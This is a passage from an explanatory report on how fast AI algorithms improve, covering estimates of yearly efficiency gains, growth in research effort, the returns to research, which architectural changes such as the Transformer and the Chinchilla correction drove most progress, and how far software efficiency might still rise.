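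| Ho and colleagues | 6 (2–50) | Models up to late 2025 | Statistical model of benchmark scores | Mostly pre-training |
| Ho's essay for Epoch AI | 10 (2–50) | Early 2026 | Personal judgement from published estimates | All training, including post-training |
| MIRI | 16–60 | 2023–2025 | Lines through the most compute-efficient models | Catch-up progress, including post-training |

The ranges are 95% intervals, except for Ho's personal guess, which has an 80% interval. The MIRI researcher personally expects a 20-fold gain in the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. A factor of two a year falls within or at the edge of every interval in the table, so judging by the statistics alone, most of these studies may be measuring the same underlying pace.

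The central estimates still differ, mostly because of what was measured rather than statistical error. Gundlach's estimate excludes improvements in data. Including the gains from cleaner data, from not repeating text during training, and from a better balance between the amount of text and model size raises his total since 2019 from about 30-fold to about 300-fold, or 2.2-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, that closes about half the gap to the threefold-a-year estimate. His competition also uses very small models. Some of its winning techniques probably don't work on large models, while several of the most important historical improvements became more valuable with scale.

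MIRI measures catch-up progress, meaning how quickly anyone can repeat a result that some model has already achieved. Developers who are catching up can use methods that the leader can't, such as distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the original training compute. The smaller model's figures usually leave out the compute that trained the larger one, so distillation looks like a huge gain in efficiency. Catch-up progress matters for predicting how soon small developers will match today's best models, but it is a poor measure of whether researchers at the frontier are running out of ideas, because distillation cannot produce a capability that no model yet has.

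Estimates also differ because of post-training, which most studies capture only in part even though much recent work has gone into it. Ho's essay lists an estimate that individual post-training techniques each match the effect of a five- to 30-fold increase in compute. It lists another that early reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, brought a roughly tenfold gain on science and mathematics benchmarks. These are one-time gains, and too little public data exists to convert them into a yearly rate. The AI company Anthropic has published a figure of threefold a year for post-training, but calls it an informal estimate and gives no reasoning.

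Estimates from the same data can also differ widely. Besides their sixfold figure, Ho and colleagues got 20-fold from a simpler regression and about tenfold from direct comparisons of models. The individual comparisons ranged from twofold to 400-fold.

Ho checks his guess of tenfold progress a year by comparing GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. At that rate, the newer model's methods would be about a million times as efficient, which sounds implausible to him because the two networks are fairly similar. At threefold a year the difference would be about 700-fold, and at 1.6-fold only about 17-fold. He thinks better data and improvements that grow with scale could explain much of the millionfold gain, but he isn't sure they account for all of it. He infers slower progress, two- to fivefold a year, from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (2025), which took about as much compute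 to train as GPT-3 (2020) but scores much higher on MMLU.

The most defensible estimate for frontier models is that algorithmic progress, including gains from better data, cuts the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of three to ten each year. Historical evidence better supports the lower end, while the higher end depends on how much post-training has added since 2024. Progress in image recognition has been close to the lower end, with the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy on ImageNet halving about every nine months, or falling 2.5-fold a year.

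### How fast research effort has grown

After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and headcount at AI laboratories as a group grew about 2.4-fold, according to figures collected in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Across the whole sector, research and engineering staff grew by only about 23% a year. The leading laboratories could expand this fast partly because they hired people who already worked on AI elsewhere. Headcounts also include people who sell products or run the company, so they are an imperfect measure of research labour.

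Spending on research compute has grown faster than staff. The same paper uses a growth rate of 3.7-fold a year, based on OpenAI's budget. Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025, including experiments and training runs, from its tax filings and later estimates by Epoch AI. They had to guess which chips OpenAI used and how fully it used them. On their figures, compute grew exponentially at nearly the same rate as the time horizon of OpenAI's models. Since time horizons doubled every seven months over roughly that period, this suggests that compute grew about 3.3-fold a year.

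Judging by OpenAI's budget, about two thirds of spending goes to compute and one third to staff. In natural logarithms, compute grows by 1.3 a year and staff by 0.85. Weighted by their spending shares, total research effort grows by 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15 a year, which is roughly a 3.2-fold annual increase. At this pace, AI developers increase their research effort 18-fold in about two and a half years, compared with 43 years for the same increase in the chip industry.

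Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) give compute far less weight in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*. They modelled AI research over five decades with the equation Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8, where Y is research output, K is the stock of computing power in the US economy, L is the number of computer scientists and systems analysts, and A is a constant for overall productivity. In this model, a 1% increase in computing power raises output by 0.2%, while a 1% increase in researchers raises it by 0.8%. The equation explains why AI papers and patents doubled only about every ten years even though computing power doubled about every two. With an exponent of 0.2, computing power has to double five times for output to double once.

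They also built an index from 8,858 combinations of a machine learning task and a dataset. It rises when someone beats a record or researchers introduce a new test. The index doubled every two and a half to three years, growing much faster than the number of papers and patents. They suspect AI's share of all computing power grew. Nvidia's revenue, for example, rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022.

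Douglas and Verstyuk's model has the advantages of a long period and a simple equation, but its weights do not come from AI research. They took the weights from the share of income that the American research and development industry pays to its employees, assuming competitive markets. Applying the same reasoning to OpenAI's budget gives compute a weight of about two thirds instead of one fifth. The model is therefore weak evidence that labour is the main input at a modern AI laboratory, and it may describe the decades before large training runs much better than the present.

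### Dividing one by the other

Under steady growth, r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, both in logarithms. If efficiency grows threefold a year and combined effort grows 3.2-fold, r is 1.10/1.15, or about 0.96. Other combinations of the figures above give quite different answers:

| Yearly growth of efficiency | r if effort is staff (2.3-fold) | r if effort is staff and compute (3.2-fold) | r if effort is compute (3.7-fold) |
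|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 3-fold | 1.29 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| 6-fold | 2.11 | 1.56 | 1.38 |
| 10-fold | 2.71 | 2.00 | 1.77 |

All the values in the table are above the 0.25 to 0.32 that economists found for the US economy as a whole, and well below the figure of about 5 for computer chips. The value 1 matters especially in forecasts where AI systems do the research, because above it each doubling of effort more than doubles efficiency.

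Replacing the old threefold estimate with Ho's tenfold one multiplies r by about 2.1, less than the several-fold increase Ho says it should produce. The factor is 2.303/1.099 because r depends on the logarithms of the growth rates. Counting sector-wide staff would make a bigger difference. With that staff growing 23% a year, threefold progress implies an r of about 5.3.

Published estimates of r also use other measures of effort. The table below includes values from Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025), and Ho and Whitfill (2025), as compiled in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*:

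| Field | Source | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Eth and Davidson (2025) give only a range, from 1 to 4, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives its own estimate of 1.07 for the efficiency of running models.

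The lowest value has the best data behind it. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarises a study by Erdil and colleagues of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. When developers change the program, they measure how much stronger it has become in Elo points, the scale used to rate chess players. More computing time also raises its rating by a known amount, so the researchers could express each improvement as the extra computing time that would have brought the same gain. They measured effort by counting the tests that developers ran on proposed changes. Such detailed records of both effort and results over time hardly exist for any other kind of software.

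Unlike language models, however, Stockfish has one narrow task, and its developers can check a change by having versions of the program play each other. A count of tests is also closer to a measure of experimental compute than of research labour. The compute-only column in the first table gives an r of 0.85 for threefold progress, almost the same as the chess value, though this could easily be a coincidence.

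For the other fields, researchers usually have only one average rate of progress and a measure of growth in the number of papers or authors. Erdil and colleagues started from a wide range of plausible values for r and adjusted it to fit that single observation. Epoch AI acknowledges that nobody can check how well a model fits with only one data point. Erdil and colleagues applied the method to computer vision, reinforcement learning, and programs for two kinds of mathematical problem, logical satisfiability and linear programming. The median r was above 1 in all four fields, but none of the results was statistically significant, and they give more weight to chess.

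Ho and Whitfill's value of 1.89 for language models is the only one in the table whose range lies entirely above 1. It relies on a count of papers about language processing, which misses ideas from other fields. The transformer, for instance, uses residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and came from image recognition research. If the wider field grew more slowly than language research, total effort grew more slowly than the count, and the true r is higher. The count also misses research that companies keep secret. If secret research grew faster than published research, the true r is lower.

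Nearly every estimate of r also counts the gains from better data but not most of the cost, which makes the estimate too high. Efficiency as Ho defines it includes those gains, but measuring research input by staff and experimental compute leaves out most of the billions of dollars that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. Estimates will be too high as well if some of the measured progress came from larger training runs rather than from research, or if an analyst applies them to a world in which the number of researchers grows but compute does not.

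Values of r from about 0.8 to 2 seem reasonable for AI software, and the best data give values near the bottom of that range. None of the evidence suggests that extra research has stopped producing improvements. But it doesn't establish that r is above 1 either, and the clearest evidence that it is depends on uncertain counts of research effort.

### Steady gains from growing effort

If improvements were already becoming harder to find more quickly than developers could add research effort, capability growth should have slowed. The ECI is the best available test of this because it covers many years.

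The method behind the index, which Ho and colleagues first applied to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. The predicted score is:

score = S(slope × (capability − difficulty))

S is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%, and the slope reflects how widely a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, the fit can place an old model and a new one on the same scale even if they have no test in common. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, but it still shows the frontier rising in a straight line over time. The capability scores also closely track the logarithm of METR's time horizons, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

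The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to an Epoch AI data insight from September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the rate after April 2024 at about 15 points a year, roughly 90% faster than before. The latest models continue the trend, with GPT-5 scoring 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scoring 166 in September 2026, a rise of about 15 points a year. Scores in Epoch AI's tables differ by about a point between editions, which is too little to hide a slowdown.

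This is strong evidence that a shortage of ideas has not yet slowed AI progress, but ideas may still have become harder to find. If research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, it rose about tenfold over two years while the yearly gain in capability stayed about the same, so developers gained about a tenth as many ECI points per unit of effort at the end as at the beginning. If ideas had not become harder to find and extra effort had translated fully into faster progress, as in Romer's model, algorithmic progress would have become ten times as fast and the ECI would have curved sharply upwards.

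As with computer chips, a steady rise is consistent with every value of r in the tables. The index also does not separate the effects of algorithms and compute. In the earlier breakdown, larger training runs accounted for almost half the yearly gain, so the same trend could continue for some time with slower algorithmic progress if developers expanded their training runs faster.

There are signs that algorithmic progress has sped up recently. Ho observes that capabilities improved in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is the likelier explanation. If training compute had stopped growing while the index kept rising at the same rate, algorithmic efficiency would have had to grow about 24-fold a year instead of fivefold, using the earlier value for k. That probably overstates the change, since outsiders know so little about post-training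 compute. Still, if training compute grew more slowly while the index rose at the same rate, algorithmic progress would have had to speed up.

One large discovery can also sustain the trend for a while. The tenfold gain that Ho's essay attributes to early reasoning models would equal about 0.41 units on Ho and colleagues' scale, or about nine months of frontier progress. The faster trend since 2024 began around when these models appeared. The speedup could come from more research or from a few unusually good ideas that developers are still working out, and two and a half years of data is not enough to tell which.

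The index also has weaknesses. It reduces capability to one number, which hides differences in what models do well. Anthropic's Claude models do better than the index predicts on a software engineering benchmark and worse on a visual one, while some of Google's Gemini models show the opposite pattern. The index also measures only what benchmarks test, so a system could keep gaining points on programming and mathematics while making little progress on the physical understanding that LeCun considers essential.

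A clearer test will come when the growth of research inputs changes. Whitfill and colleagues modelled a case in which experimental compute is the only input that matters for algorithmic progress. In their model, time horizons grow in proportion to research compute, so if compute growth halves, the growth of time horizons soon halves too. They applied the model to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which the company's compute grows more slowly from about 2028. Models would reach a one-month time horizon at a 50% success rate in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, they would reach it seven years later than the simple trend suggests. These delays depend on the assumption that more research labour, human or AI, cannot make up for slower growth in compute.

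## Which improvements mattered, and how much room is left

A yearly rate of algorithmic progress doesn't show whether the gains came from hundreds of refinements or from a few large discoveries. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated this by rebuilding old and new language models and measuring how much compute each change saved. They started from the estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that pre-training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small models, the changes they tested together gave less than a tenfold gain. They concluded that most of the rest came from two changes whose efficiency gains grow with the size of the training run.

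### Taking a Transformer apart

Gundlach and colleagues measured each change by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute an older method would need to match a newer one. They took a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an older version, and recorded how much compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They chose 5.3 because it was the lowest loss that every variant could reach. This is a poor loss, since a model at that level typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 0.5%.

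| Change | What the component does | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | Decides how to adjust the parameters after each batch of text | 1.67 |
| Normalising before each step instead of after | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range | 1.87 |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm | Does the same with a simpler formula | 1.09 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding | Marks the order of the tokens | 1.44 |
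| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | Transforms the signal between layers | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Set how large the adjustments are over the course of training | Under 1.05 |

If these gains were independent, the last five rows together would make a model about 3.55 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues checked this by undoing all five changes at once, which produced a model close to an early Transformer. The modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient as that one.

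They found a similar shortfall when they compared the modern Transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the usual design for processing language before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, while a Transformer can compare all the tokens in a passage directly. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9.

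Their explanation is that components work best with the parts they were designed for. Putting a Model T engine in a modern car would overstate how much engines have improved, because the old engine would hold back the modern car more than it held back the Model T. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, though. The 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to many training runs, while comparing single runs gives 2.7 and 5.9. Both methods give less than the gains multiplied together.

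Three other improvements were hard to test in such small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from earlier research. They allowed a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, about 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. With these included, their total is about 76, still 290 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate.

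### A gap that widens with compute

To look for the missing factor, they trained Transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 million to 20.5 million. They subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the unpredictability of text, from each model's loss to get the reducible loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to bring the reducible loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5.

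The Transformer is therefore a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that its compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of compute. A scale-independent improvement would have had the same gain at both thresholds. For both designs, the results fit a curve of the form:

reducible loss = k × compute^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so a tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by about 19% for the Transformer and 14% for the LSTM. The Transformer's compute-equivalent gain over the LSTM therefore nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold. Extending the curves gives a gain of about 77 at 2017 compute levels and more than 350 at 2023 levels.

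The modern Transformer's exponent (0.093) was almost the same as the early one's (0.089). Even if that difference persisted, the modern version would be only about twice as efficient at 2023 compute levels. The refinements since 2017 therefore seem to give a modest gain at any scale.

The other scale-dependent change is the correction behind Chinchilla. Developers before 2022 could follow a rule published by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, which put most of any extra compute into a larger model. Under that rule, ten times the compute meant a model about 5.4 times as large trained on 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by roughly the same factor, about 3.2. The two rules nearly agree for training runs of around 10^20 operations but diverge as runs get larger. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the effect from the published Chinchilla formula instead of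 running experiments. They estimate that correcting the rule improves efficiency by a factor of about 1.2 at 10^20 operations and 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22, the training compute they give for a notable model in 2023.

At that 2023 level, switching from LSTMs to Transformers gives a 352-fold gain and the Chinchilla correction a 3.7-fold gain. Everything else Gundlach and colleagues included, mainly mixture-of-experts designs, gives 2.6-fold. These gains multiply to about 3,360, so they divided up the total on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the Transformer accounts for 72% of the total, and the two scale-dependent changes (the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction) together account for 88%.

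The measured rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on which architecture is the baseline. Suppose developers had adopted today's Transformers and then only made them bigger. Algorithmic efficiency would still appear to grow by 63% a year relative to the LSTM, because the gain from the original switch increases with the size of training runs, but it would not grow at all relative to an ordinary Transformer. Using the 63% figure to estimate the returns to research would credit researchers with gains that came from buying more computers.

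### How far to trust the 88%

The experiments took three days on eight graphics processors from 2017. The largest Transformer run used on the order of 10^17 operations, so the results for 2023 extrapolate the curves to roughly 100,000 times as much compute. Extrapolating that far makes the results very sensitive to small errors. Changing the difference between the two exponents by up to 25% in either direction, while keeping the curves matched to the experiments at 10^16 operations, gives a total gain anywhere from 485 to 35,860. A cruder version of the same check gives a range of 17 to 2.16 million.

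The estimated total has also changed as the work was revised. Gundlach and colleagues put it at 6,930 in their abstract for a 2026 conference, about twice the present figure. The share due to the two changes has been steadier. It was close to 90% in that abstract and 91%, at 2025 compute levels, in an earlier summary by MIT FutureTech, the laboratory where several of the researchers work. So the conclusion that two changes dominate is much firmer than any estimate of how much they contributed.

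The 88% is also a share of only the gains the researchers reconstructed, which are about 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate they were trying to explain. Their total excludes gains from data and tokenisation, and everything since 2023, including reasoning models. If other improvements made up the entire shortfall, the two changes would still account for about 72% of the progress on a logarithmic scale. This assumes that the comparison was fair to the LSTM, which isn't certain. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Something similar happened with plain gradient descent, which researchers long thought much worse than Adam, AdamW's predecessor, for training Transformers, until recent work found that the right settings nearly close the gap.

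The supposedly constant gain from mixture-of-experts designs may depend on scale too. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, cites two papers on these designs. One estimates a gain of 7 at 10^22 operations and the other a gain of 20 at 10^20, and both find that the gain rises with compute. The estimates are inconsistent, but both are well above the factor of 2 that Gundlach and colleagues used. Replacing that 2 with 7 would raise the total from 3,360 to nearly 12,000 and give scale-dependent changes an even larger share.

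### Optimisers that stop helping

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence on small refinements, from models about 40 times as large. It compared AdamW with ten other optimisers, which are procedures that adjust a network's parameters during training. Developers still mostly use AdamW, even though papers often claim that newer optimisers train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast.

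Wen and colleagues suspected that the papers had compared new optimisers with a poorly tuned AdamW. Many used settings from GPT-3, and changing just the learning rate made AdamW train a 100-million-parameter model up to twice as fast, so much of the claimed advantage was available without a new optimiser. For a fairer test, the researchers tuned each optimiser separately on models of up to about 500 million parameters, extrapolated the best settings to 1.2 billion, and varied the amount of training text from one to eight times the Chinchilla-recommended amount.

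No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as the well-tuned AdamW. The best ones, such as Muon and Soap, adjust whole blocks of parameters together instead of one parameter at a time. They were 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast on the smallest models but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues measured speed by the amount of text needed to reach a given loss. These optimisers can add up to 10% to the computation for each step, so they could save almost no computation in the largest models.

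Gundlach and colleagues found the opposite for the Transformer, whose gains grew with size instead of shrinking. Wen and colleagues' results also show that a small experiment can easily mislead. The loss curves of two optimisers sometimes crossed late in training, so a researcher who stopped early would have picked the wrong one. Semenov and colleagues (2025) found that a different group of optimisers beat Muon. Wen and colleagues think this was largely because Semenov's team used much smaller batches of text for each parameter update.

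Refinements can still be worthwhile. The Chinese developer Moonshot used a variant of Muon to train its large model Kimi K2, and a 10% saving on a very expensive training run can pay for a lot of research. Some components also make training more stable or let it finish sooner without reducing the number of operations, which would not show up as a gain in any of these experiments. But a team that adds up the improvements reported in separate papers will probably overestimate the total gain, because some gains come from weak comparisons, some shrink at scale and some overlap.

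### If compute stopped growing

Gundlach and colleagues infer from their results that limits on compute would also slow algorithmic progress. Some methods give a larger advantage at larger scale, and a developer that could not scale up would get no further gains from the ones it already uses. It would also find it harder to discover new methods of this kind, since their advantage may be too small to notice except in a large run.

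Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case. The usual assumption is that capability depends on effective compute, A × T, where T is training compute. They contrast this with:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Under this assumption, better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by the available compute. If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. Raising A alone to 1,000 would increase capability to 10,000 under the usual assumption, but here it stays at 100. Real algorithms are unlikely to be limited so strictly. The example mainly shows that we cannot infer the effect of raising A alone from data collected while A and T rose together.

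Two rough estimates suggest that the effect is large but doesn't stop progress. Forethought's essay, using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures, calculates that efficiency at a fixed 10^18 operations doubled about every 13 months, compared with about every seven months along the historical path of growing compute. Most of the slower progress came from the switch to Transformers, so the doubling time would be far longer without it. For image recognition, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden compare two estimates in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Efficiency doubles every 16 months in the estimate that holds the capability level fixed, and every nine months in the one that doesn't. They therefore cut their estimate of the returns to research by nearly half for a future in which hardware stays the same.

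Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large training runs. They say Gundlach and colleagues showed this "conclusively", which is too strong for an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest it happened because developers expected compute to keep growing, and so had good reason to look for methods that would work well at the next scale. There was little incentive to look for methods that needed more compute than developers had, and they couldn't have tested them anyway. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that inventors work on whatever their circumstances reward. If compute stopped growing, researchers might try to get more out of runs of a fixed size, as many academic laboratories already do.

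The NanoGPT speedrun gives this reply some support. Its entrants have a reason to improve one small model, and since it began in 2024 they have made training roughly 30 times as efficient, partly with techniques that probably don't carry over to large models. But academic researchers have worked with little compute for much longer, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate only about a 20-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 for training runs of 10^16 operations. Many academics were probably looking for methods that larger laboratories would adopt, so this history only partly tests what a determined search at fixed scale would find. Still, it makes a slowdown the more likely outcome, at least until researchers change what they look for.

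Forethought adds that a freeze after a large expansion might turn out differently, because each new scale may make new improvements possible and researchers may have explored few of them when the expansion ends. A developer that stopped at 10^32 operations could have many more improvements left to find than one that stopped at 10^27. Forethought calls its conclusions uncertain, and nobody can check this one in advance. Even so, someone can accept everything Gundlach and colleagues say about the past and still expect rapid progress at a fixed but very large scale.

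The question also affects proposals to limit the size of training runs. One draft international agreement would cap them at 10^24 operations and restrict algorithmic research, because its drafters believe the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. If much of that fall depends on growing compute, a cap alone would slow progress for longer than they assume.

### What people count as progress

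Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, tries to categorize the different things that forecasters count as algorithmic progress. The categories are the main value of his account. He says he has no experience training LLMs, and he relies heavily on Gundlach and colleagues, so his account does not independently confirm their results.

He estimates that changes to the core learning method, such as network designs and optimisers, have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year, not counting the Transformer. He attributes a factor of two to three to mixture-of-experts designs, less than 1.5 to the small refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and perhaps another factor of two to tricks they left out. He puts methods for handling long documents in a separate category, which he thinks is very important but cannot quantify. Better training data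 is another category. Reinforcement learning, reasoning and the ability to use images or tools form a further one, because they let models do new things and don't just reduce the compute needed for old results.

The remaining category is engineering that fits a model to particular machines. Byrnes suspects that these gains are being counted twice. Suppose a developer uses 60% of the theoretical speed of its chips. It buys more chips, and the connections between them become congested, so the share drops to 40%. Its engineers then get the share back up to 60%. Inside the company, this looks like a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. But an outsider who has already counted the new chips would count the same improvement twice by adding the 1.5, because efficiency has only returned to where it started.

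Byrnes uses his list to question a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that algorithms improve about fourfold a year. Over seven years, that rate would produce a roughly 16,000-fold gain, which Byrnes finds impossible to reconcile with the list. Amodei may have meant that the rate had only recently become so high, and he knows far more than Byrnes about what happens inside a leading laboratory. But he did not publish a breakdown, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the fourfold rate comes from new methods and how much from engineering or data.

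As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It cost about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, a roughly 600-fold fall. He tentatively attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 8 to better data, 5 to better learning methods and 2.5 to engineering. He chose these factors to multiply to 600, so they show only that his account is possible. Cunningham and colleagues mention a 700-fold fall since 2019 in the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's loss as one simple measure of algorithmic efficiency. If hardware and data contributed as much to that fall as Byrnes thinks they did to the fall in cost, learning methods have improved far less than 700-fold.

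Byrnes connects this to an older argument about machine learning. One view is that researchers quickly get close to the best a given approach can do, and then need a different approach to go much further. The other is that every approach has a huge stock of improvements that take thousands of person-years to find. He thinks the history of LLMs is weak evidence for the first view.

### How far away the ceiling is

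Some components have little room left to improve. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a kernel, the code that carries out one kind of calculation on a chip, already reaches 50% of the chip's possible speed, further research can at most double its speed. Byrnes gives a similar limit for quantisation, which saves memory and time by storing each parameter with fewer bits, since developers can't go below one bit. Work on such components can continue indefinitely because each new chip needs its own adjustments, but it cannot multiply efficiency year after year. Other algorithms have become more efficient by orders of magnitude, and Cunningham and colleagues think these improvements may continue.

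A component that improves without limit may still do little for the whole. Suppose that training consists of two necessary parts, each taking half of the compute. In Cunningham and colleagues' notation:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If researchers make the second part ten times as efficient and leave the first alone, total compute falls to 55% of its original level, a 1.8-fold gain. Even if the second part needed no compute at all, the gain would be only twofold, and any further gain would have to come from the first part, which researchers have found harder to improve.

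The limits of today's components don't add up to a limit for AI as a whole, because researchers can replace a component entirely, as they did when they moved from LSTMs to Transformers. Davidson and Houlden therefore use the human brain as a reference point. They estimate that the software of a hypothetical AI system able to do all AI research by itself could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (a million-fold to ten-quadrillion-fold) before reaching what they call effective limits. They hold training compute fixed and measure the gain in capability by how much more compute would have been needed to achieve it without better software.

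The estimate begins with the gap between that system and a person. They assume that training the system takes 10^28 operations, and cite an estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 over a lifetime of learning. That makes the system four orders of magnitude less efficient than a person, which they widen to a range of two to six because both figures are so uncertain. They then list ways in which learning could become more efficient than it is in humans:

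| Source of improvement | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Far more experience for a brain of the same size | 10 | 100,000 |
| Spending more of the time on relevant material | 3 | 10 |
| Better teaching material | 3 | 300 |
| No biological limits on signals and wiring | 3 | 100 |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 | 10 |
| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3 | 30 |
| Direct communication between copies | 3 | 10 |
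| All multiplied together | about 7,000 | about 10^14 |

That comes to 4 to 14 orders of magnitude beyond human learning. They cut the upper end to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some of the factors might overlap.

Davidson and Houlden say that this part of their work involves "a fair amount of guesswork". The low end of their estimate assumes that every factor is at least 3, although nothing in the list rules out a value close to 1. Multiplying the factors also assumes that they are independent. Gundlach and colleagues found that this assumption exaggerated the gains even for a few well-understood components in a tiny model.

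The largest factor depends especially heavily on its assumptions. It comes from applying the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter to a brain with some 10^14 connections, and counting one piece of data per second over 30 years, or about 10^9 in all. By this count, people learn from far less data than the rule prescribes for a brain of that size. But at LeCun's rate for a child's vision, about 10^14 bytes in four years, thirty years would supply about 7.5 bytes per connection. That is much nearer to 20, so most of the supposed inefficiency would disappear. Neither a byte of vision nor a second of life is equivalent to a token of text, and there is little reason to expect a rule fitted to Transformers to hold for brains.

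The comparison up to the human level is better supported, because people do learn from limited experience, but it counts only what happens within one lifetime. A newborn's brain already has a structure that took evolution hundreds of millions of years to produce, whereas developers usually start training from random numbers. The genome holds only around 10^9 bits, so evolution cannot have passed on much detailed knowledge, but it may have passed on a learning method that is very hard to find. The figure of 10^28 operations is a guess about a system that nobody has built.

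Gains of this size have no precedent. Davidson and Houlden note that Epoch AI found a roughly hundredfold gain over three years in the efficiency of reaching GPT-2's level, and no examples of much larger gains over any period. Even the low end of their range exceeds the 22,000-fold gain estimated for 2012 to 2023. Modern language models have existed for less than a decade, so the lack of precedent is not strong evidence against such gains, but past progress doesn't show that they are achievable either.

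If efficiency kept improving three- to tenfold a year, six orders of magnitude of further improvement would take about 6 to 13 years. Two orders of magnitude, the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range for catching up with human learning, would take about 2 to 4 years. If the limit is as far off as they think, any slowdown in the next few years would have to come from the difficulty of finding improvements, because many would remain.

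## Limits of human researchers

Even if many improvements to AI remain to be found, the limits of human researchers could slow progress. New researchers may have to learn more before they can contribute, larger teams may repeat one another's work, and few people may be good at judging which experiments are worth running. These problems plausibly make research less efficient, but it is much harder to show that any of them determines how fast AI progresses.

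### More to learn before contributing

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, Benjamin Jones (2008) began by observing that nobody is born knowing what earlier researchers discovered. (He is a different economist from Charles Jones, whose growth equation AI forecasters use.) As knowledge accumulates, newcomers must study for longer or specialise more narrowly, and narrow specialists need teammates. For example, the two engineers who conceived the microprocessor didn't know how to turn their design into a working chip and needed a third who did.

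Jones looked for this burden in 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Among inventors whose birth dates he could find, the age at first patent rose by about eight months per decade. Solo inventors also became about 6% less likely each decade to switch fields between patents. Longer education should normally broaden people's knowledge, so it is hard to explain why inventors both started later and specialized more unless there was more to learn.

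He also compared fields by the depth of knowledge behind each patent, which he measured by counting the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Deeper fields had larger teams and more specialised inventors. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices. But inventors in almost every field got their first patent at about 29. Jones argues that because people choose their field, one that required many more years of study for the same income would lose recruits. Newcomers to a deep field therefore study for about as long as anyone else and learn a smaller part of it.

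In the law of motion, this burden is part of the difficulty parameter β. Jones's growth formula amounts to:

β = β₀ + s × n

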